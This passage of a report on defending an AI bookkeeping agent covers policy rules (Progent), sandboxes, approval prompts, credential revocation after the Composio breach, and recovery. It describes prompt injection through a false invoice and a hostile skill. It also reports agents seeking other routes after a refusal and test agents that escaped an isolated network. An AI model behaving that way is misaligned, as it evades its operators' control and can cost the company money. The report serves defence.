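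A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and can propose changes during the work. Software then compares the old and new rules. A change takes effect automatically if the new rules allow only tool calls that the old rules allowed. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Progent also requires extra model use to write and update the rules.

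Whether Progent would stop the payment to 9920 depends on the first set of rules. If they allow only confirmed accounts, adding 9920 would expand them and would need approval. But if they allow any account, because the model doesn't yet have information about whom the company owes, the false invoice could lead it to allow payments only to 9920. That change narrows the policy, so it would take effect without approval. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining permissions are right. The company should put its confirmed accounts in a fixed policy, which Progent applies first and which the rules for a particular task can't override.

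Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. They also exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, so Progent wouldn't catch a false summary of the month's payments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and the guarantee depends on the rules being correct.

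### Sandboxes with restricted networks

A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives an agent's programs access only to chosen files and network addresses. The bookkeeping agent's sandbox could allow connections only to the mail provider, the bank and the model provider. If a hostile skill contained an instruction to upload bank statements to a stranger's server, the sandbox would block the connection even if the model followed it.

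The sandbox would not stop the payment to 9920, because the agent needs access to the bank. The agent could also e-mail the statements to the stranger through the permitted mail provider. How well a sandbox works depends so much on what each permitted service can do that a general success rate would mean little. Running a sandbox takes few resources per task, but an administrator has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and tasks that need an unlisted site will fail.

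Support services are also a risk. Lu and Bengio (2026) recount in *AI Safety* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated network through a package server they could still reach, then attacked Hugging Face.

### Filters and model training

Filters and training are easier to adopt because the agent can work as before, but published filters have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them.

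Training has made some models much more resistant to attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without the CaMeL defense, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, in 1.5% with Fable 5, and in none of 949 runs with GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had no measurable security benefit for GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, although it still reduced the number of tasks completed. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's resistance may not extend to attacks outside the benchmark.

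A new attack can overcome a model's training, but no wording of the attack can add a payment to a CaMeL program that doesn't contain one. An operator can also combine training with external rules. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and adding Progent lowered that to 0.5%.

### What an approval prompt has to show

Companies often ask a person to decide what the software can't. If the accountant sees only "Pay Dahl Printing $640?", she will probably approve the false invoice because she expects a bill from Dahl. A useful prompt would show that the payment goes to an account ending in 9920, that Dahl's confirmed account ends in 4417, and that the new number came from an email.

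The harness should write this approval prompt from the tool call and the company's records. If the model writes it, the invoice that changed the account number may also influence the description. Microsoft recommends building prompts from the underlying tool calls, splitting combined actions into their parts, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

Even when each approval prompt is clear, a user can miss the combined effect of several actions. The accountant might separately approve adding a contact, exporting the payment list and sending a file to that contact, without realising that an outsider will receive the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to the relevant earlier steps and shows their combined effect.

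People also stop reading prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often a review prevents one.

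Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A harness that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference may therefore grant a permanent permission because a user was tired of reviewing prompts. Microsoft's red team found that approval steps were the safeguard it could bypass most consistently.

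Coding agents already reduce the number of approval prompts in several ways. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve one action or grant broader permission for a session or longer, and Claude Code has an automatic mode intended partly to reduce fatigue from repeated prompts. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated review systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

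Rare, specific approvals are more promising. Human review stopped every attack in Shi and colleagues' experiment, though a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more careful than a busy accountant. When a person refuses an action, the system also has to block other ways of getting the same result, because agents often look for them. If the accountant refuses a payment through the bank's API, the agent should not be able to make it on the bank's website.

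### How much flexibility to give up

Researchers disagree about whether strict architectures are practical for general use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They would rather build more limited agents with stronger security guarantees. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose fewer tasks, which supports this view because it suggests that part of the loss will shrink as models improve.

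According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), researchers have applied designs like CaMeL only to simple environments with a small set of well-defined actions. Websites don't provide such a set. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) added GPT-5 as a blind planner to two open models that operate a screen. Completion rose by 8.6 points for the smaller model but only 2.5 for the larger, which did worse in three applications, including Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird. A blind plan may rule out strategies that a capable model would find by looking at the screen. These results don't contradict those of Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used the same model for planning and reading. Here, much of the gain may have come from giving a weak model a stronger planner.

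Better planning can't recover every lost task. If the accountant asks the agent to do whatever a letter from the tax office requires, a planner that isn't allowed to read the letter can't choose the necessary steps. Garby and colleagues cite another team's test in a simulated chat workplace, where CaMeL completed seven of 21 tasks and a different system with comparable policies completed eight. That team observed that many of the tasks required information flows that no secure policy would allow.

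The defenders have the better case when the task is paying invoices, because the steps are much the same every month and a mistake costs money. The critics are right about open-ended work, but such work rarely requires access to the bank. If the company wants to find a cheaper printer, a second agent with no access to the bank or the mailbox can search the web freely and report to the accountant, not to the agent that pays invoices.

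## How should operators detect failures and restore service?

Even an agent with narrow permissions stops working if the company that holds its credentials has to cancel them. In May 2026 this happened to customers of Composio, which stores tokens and keys for other companies' agents and makes tool calls on their behalf. An attacker stole some of the credentials, and Composio's emergency measures then cut off many agents whose credentials the attacker may never have accessed.

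### The break-in at Composio

Composio (2026) published a bulletin on 21 May and updated it over the following days. It describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, apparently written by a language model, until one got him into an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its systems and report faults in its connectors, the code that links agents to services.
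2. Through the tool he reached the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. He registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tool calls, and eventually ran his own code there.
4. The attack exposed 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other services, including 12 to Gmail. Together they made up about 0.3% of active connections.
5. The attacker probably also had access to a cache with 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio.

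The attacker got in through a tool meant to keep the service running. Repair tools need wide access because they have to change broken systems, so an operator should limit them as strictly as an agent that pays invoices. A tool that reports faults, for example, doesn't need a route to the systems that change code.

Composio's investigation was still under way when it wrote this account, and it declined to say what data the attacker had read. Its measures against him had clearer effects:

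| Measure | Effect on working agents |
|---|---|
| Revoked all GitHub tokens and the tokens it could at about 100 services | Users had to reconnect their accounts |
| Revoked the 5,241 keys in the cache | Customers' live applications may have gone down |
| Deleted every API key created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on 22 May | Applications stopped until the customer installed a new key |
| Restricted existing keys to network addresses the customer had recently used | Valid keys failed with a 403 from a VPN or a changed address |
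| Took its dashboard down while it altered the login code | Customers had trouble managing their connections |

The bulletin first warned about API keys at 5 a.m. on Saturday, 23 May, and Composio began deleting the keys 18 hours later. Composio's *Dashboard down* (2026) records about 15 hours of degraded dashboard service, starting the next day. Deleting every key was defensible because Composio could not tell which ones had leaked, and thieves with automated tools can use a key within minutes. But a customer whose only developer was away that weekend would have lost service even if nobody had stolen its key.

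Composio's customers had to act before they knew the extent of the theft. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz, a platform for AI agents, was unaffected, but later the same day advised all users to replace their keys. Hatz disabled all 14 of its Composio integrations. It could offer official replacements for eight, but not for Gmail, so a bookkeeping agent that read invoices there would have had to wait or use another intermediary.

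Mintlify, which makes documentation software, announced the problem at 18:32 UTC on 23 May and had disabled the affected features and revoked its own Composio credentials by 20:41, according to Pingoru's *Mintlify incident* (2026). It could report only that it had "attempted" to revoke its customers' credentials. Its GitHub connections were safe because it handled those itself.

### What revocation leaves working

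Deleting a connection at an intermediary does not necessarily invalidate the token. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) explains that deletion stops further calls through the connection, but Composio asks the service to revoke the token only if the customer turns on a setting that is off by default. With that setting off, a thief with a copy of the bookkeeping company's mailbox token could still read invoices after the company had deleted the connection.

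Composio also couldn't revoke some tokens. It put these at under 5% of connections and gave Google as an example. If a Workspace administrator has approved an application for the whole company, Google may refuse an intermediary's request to revoke the token and leave it valid. The administrator then has to remove the application.

Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) warns that neither Hyperagent, an agent platform, nor Composio could invalidate API keys that users had entered by hand, so users had to delete each key at the service that issued it. Hyperagent checked the OAuth revocations itself and gave users a page listing every connection, its type and its status.

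Revoking a credential may not stop work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process end, but a job the agent had queued still runs. The bookkeeping agent might schedule a payment on Wednesday for Friday. If the bank checks the key only when it accepts the order, revoking the key on Thursday won't stop the payment.

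Zhu and Wang propose that every service check authority again when an action takes effect, and refuse the action if the authority it relies on has been withdrawn. In their tests, late actions went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority centrally, and failed when the services also made this check. The tests used no real services, so they support the design's logic but don't show that it is practical. If a service can't confirm that it has blocked late actions, Zhu and Wang would record the outcome as unknown, which is a good rule for operators too.

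A revocation can also be received but fail to reach the programs that enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with two receivers, each of which informed four gateways of revocations. The gateways checked permissions before passing on an agent's tool calls. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the four disconnected gateways continued to accept calls, and 112 of 225 test calls went through. That proportion reflects the experiment's design, in which half the gateways were disconnected, and doesn't measure how often this happens in real systems.

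The researchers then revoked a live agent's access mid-task. When the revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's later calls failed. When the revocation got stuck at a receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes to files and databases. An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that access has ended. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents doing high-impact work could pause until every gateway confirms the change. A small company can check more simply by requesting its account balance with the old bank key and confirming that the bank refuses.

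### Shared revocation signals

A service may keep accepting a one-hour token for most of an hour after someone withdraws the access behind it. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for notifying services sooner. If the accountant loses her laptop, her company's identity provider can send a signed message to each connected service, which can then end her sessions and those of the agent acting for her. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* describes two companion standards that define these messages, one for events such as ended sessions and changed credentials, and the other for compromised or disabled accounts.

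The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved all three standards in September 2025, but support is still limited. Eight implementations from seven companies, including Google, IBM and Okta but no banks, took part in a public test the following month (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). Google Workspace's ability to receive such signals was then in closed beta (*Available in closed beta*, 2025). A further specification, which sets the minimum features a product must support, was not yet final in September 2026 because reviewers had asked for changes.

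*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, applies these signals to agents. According to API Evangelist, the draft makes subscribing to them optional but requires anyone who receives a revocation to stop using the withdrawn access. An IETF working group adopted the draft in September 2026, so its rules may still change. Until the bank and the mail provider support such signals, the bookkeeping company has to revoke access at each service separately.

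### Noticing that something is wrong

Some failures produce no error. Composio's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an April outage in which the triggers that alert agents to new events in Slack, Outlook and two other services were down for about 36 hours, affecting roughly 700 customers. Composio's *Notice history* (2026) warns that events from a Microsoft outage in November may never have arrived, and some customers had to reconnect Outlook and turn their triggers back on afterward.

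The bookkeeping company can detect this by sending itself a marked test invoice every morning. If the agent hasn't recorded it within an hour, the harness alerts the accountant. After an outage, the agent should search the mailbox for everything that arrived during the outage, because the missed triggers may not be sent later.

Detecting theft requires a different check, because a thief with a valid key causes no failed sign-ins. The security firm Trend Micro notes that attacks through OAuth grants rarely set off standard detection. The company should therefore compare the bank's list of payments with its own payment database every day. A payment that appears only at the bank came from somebody else using the key, or from an employee paying by hand. A thief could still take $2,000 between daily checks, so it is also worth having the bank send an immediate alert about every new payee.

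Once the accountant finds a suspicious payment, she needs a log that shows who requested it and why. According to API Evangelist, the IETF draft says records should include the agent's identity, the person it acted for, the resource, the decision and an identifier shared by related entries. Adding the task makes the records easier to read. An entry might show that the bookkeeping agent, acting for the accountant on the April invoices, requested a $640 payment to the account ending in 4417 and that the harness allowed it. If the harness puts the same identifier on the e-mail and the payment, she can trace one to the other.

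Attackers try to destroy such records. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker ran malicious code in more than 1,800 repositories and, within a minute, reversed the change and began deleting the logs. In October 2026 an intruder at the gateway maker LiteLLM used one engineer's account solely to delete records. Accidents can also destroy records. OpenAI lost audit entries about the creation and deletion of customers' API keys in February and could restore only some of them. An operator should therefore copy each entry to a separate store as it appears, and give the agent permission to add entries but not to change them.

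More detailed logs help investigators but are also more useful to a thief. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM believes the intruder took the engineers' tokens from LiteLLM's own logs. The harness should remove credentials before it writes a log entry. It should still save the text of the invoices, but let only investigators read it, because they need that text to find out which sentence misled the agent.

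### An inventory and overlapping keys

A company can't revoke a credential quickly if nobody remembers that it exists. The bookkeeping company needs a list like this one, with a named owner for every grant and a deputy for when the owner is away:

| Grant | Owner | Where to revoke it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank key | Accountant | The bank's settings | Payments to suppliers |
| Mailbox access | Administrator | The mail provider's administration page | Reading invoices and replying to suppliers |
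| Model key | Developer | The model provider's settings | The whole agent |

The list should also record which programs use each credential, such as a monthly report that shares the agent's bank key.

For planned replacement, two keys should work side by side for a short time:

1. The owner creates a new key with the same or narrower permissions.
2. She installs it in every program on the list.
3. She checks the bank's log until no request has used the old key for a full cycle of work. If the monthly report uses the key, that means a month, or running the report early.
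4. She revokes the old key and tests that the bank rejects it.

Some companies can't do this because a service allows only one key at a time, so they have to plan a short interruption, preferably when no payment is due.

In an emergency, the overlap also gives the thief more time. After somebody broke into OpenCode, a maker of coding agents, in October 2026, the security company Safeguard advised affected customers to create new keys before revoking the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. That order is reasonable if a replacement takes a few minutes and the key can do limited damage. It is wrong for the bank key, because a thief can take $2,000 a day, while a day without payments usually costs the company nothing, since most of its invoices are due after 30 days.

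### Reduced modes and drills

An operator can keep part of a service running by deciding beforehand what the agent may do when something fails. If the bank key is gone, a bookkeeping agent can still read invoices and prepare a payment list for the accountant to pay by hand. If the mailbox is down, the agent can still pay invoices it has already checked. The credentials or the proxy have to enforce these limits. O'Leary describes such settings at Composio, where an administrator can limit a session to read-only tools or end it at once.

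Read-only work isn't always safe. If the company suspects a hostile message or a stolen mailbox token, the agent should stop completely, because it may leak more information or save false notes if it continues to read mail.

Drills show whether these plans work. Once a quarter, the company could revoke the mailbox grant without warning the person on duty and measure how long it takes for somebody to notice, for the agent to switch to its reduced mode, and for service to return. It should also check that the agent reported the loss and didn't look for another way in. Other drills could cover a lost bank key, a suspended mailbox and a developer on holiday. Each drill takes some working time and may delay an invoice, so it's best to run them in a quiet week.

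### Recovering the bookkeeping agent

Suppose that on Tuesday at 9:10 a.m. the daily check finds a payment of $1,900 that isn't in the payment database. Someone has used the bank key, and the company doesn't yet know how they got it or what else they changed.

1. **Stop the agent.** The accountant uses a switch in the harness that blocks all tool calls and automatic restarts.
2. **Revoke its access.** She notes each credential's identifier, revokes the bank key, and cancels scheduled payments. The administrator then revokes the mailbox grant and the model key. They test that every old credential fails.
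3. **Preserve the logs.** The developer copies the logs of the harness, the bank and the mail provider, together with the memory file and the latest checkpoint.
4. **Check payments with the bank.** The accountant asks the bank to recover the $1,900 and goes through every payment since the last date on which the company is sure the key was safe.
5. **Clean the memory.** The developer removes false notes and anything derived from them, and restores suppliers' account numbers from confirmed records.
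6. **Issue narrower credentials.** Once the company has closed the route by which the key leaked, the accountant creates a key that can pay only confirmed accounts, and only from the proxy's network address.
7. **Restart.** The agent first works through the missed invoices without permission to pay. If its payment list is correct, the accountant lets it pay again, and the harness follows the procedure for a safe restart.

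The accountant should stop the agent first because this takes seconds and keeps the agent from reacting to its lost access. Stopping the agent doesn't stop the thief, so the accountant should revoke the key immediately afterward, even if the switch fails. The bank key should be revoked before the others because its misuse can cost the company the most.

Investigators sometimes watch an intruder before shutting him out, which can reveal what he is after. Here, that would cost the company up to $2,000 a day. Revoking the key doesn't erase the logs if copies already exist elsewhere, but cleaning the memory destroys evidence, so the developer has to copy the memory file first.

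Operators should check the bank's records before the agent's memory because the records are independent of the agent and can show which notes in its memory are false. Calling the bank early also improves the chance of getting the money back. Operators have to clean the memory and close the leak before they issue new credentials. Otherwise the agent could act on a false note when it makes the next payment, or malware on the server could copy the new key.

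In step 2 the company should also look for ways back in that the thief has created, such as unfamiliar keys, users and mail-forwarding rules. In the GitHub campaign, the attacker changed settings at Amazon and Microsoft and could still sign in after the victim had replaced every secret. The company also shouldn't receive the bank's reset codes in the mailbox the agent used. Composio found that its attacker had taken employees' Gmail tokens and used e-mailed sign-in links to enter other systems.

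### Backups that would defeat revocation

Several measures that keep an agent running could also let it continue after its operator has withdrawn access. Suppose the harness holds a second bank key and switches to it whenever the main one fails. The spare is useful during an ordinary fault. But if the accountant revokes the main key because the agent is paying the wrong people, the harness treats the revocation as a fault and switches to the spare, so the agent can keep making payments.

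The harness can avoid this by treating outages and refusals differently. After a 503, it may use a backup the company has approved. After a 401 or 403, it may only renew an expired token in the normal way, and otherwise it stops. The accountant should hold the spare key, and the agent should not have permission to create keys, consent to new access or change its own limits. Restoring a checkpoint must not bring back old permissions.

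Operators can also make authority lapse by default. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, discussed in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), requires a parent agent to prove regularly that it is still running, and its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop. Under the bookkeeping company's overnight delegation, the agent similarly loses access within an hour after the identity server stops renewing its token, even if a revocation message gets lost.

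*VERA* (2026) proposes that an operator should revoke one particular delegation without stopping work that somebody else has independently authorised. If the warehouse manager has separately allowed the agent to read delivery notices, it can keep reading them after the accountant withdraws her permission to pay. Zhu and Wang add that the continuing work must rely only on the manager's permission, so the agent couldn't use it to finish the accountant's payments.

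Some interruptions cause harm. If the agent ran payroll, a wrongly revoked key could leave employees unpaid. The operator should prepare for that with a manual procedure and a second person who can restore access. The agent shouldn't restore its own access, because it can't tell a mistaken revocation from a justified one. When the bookkeeping agent loses its key, it should list the unpaid invoices with their due dates, tell the accountant, and wait for her decision.
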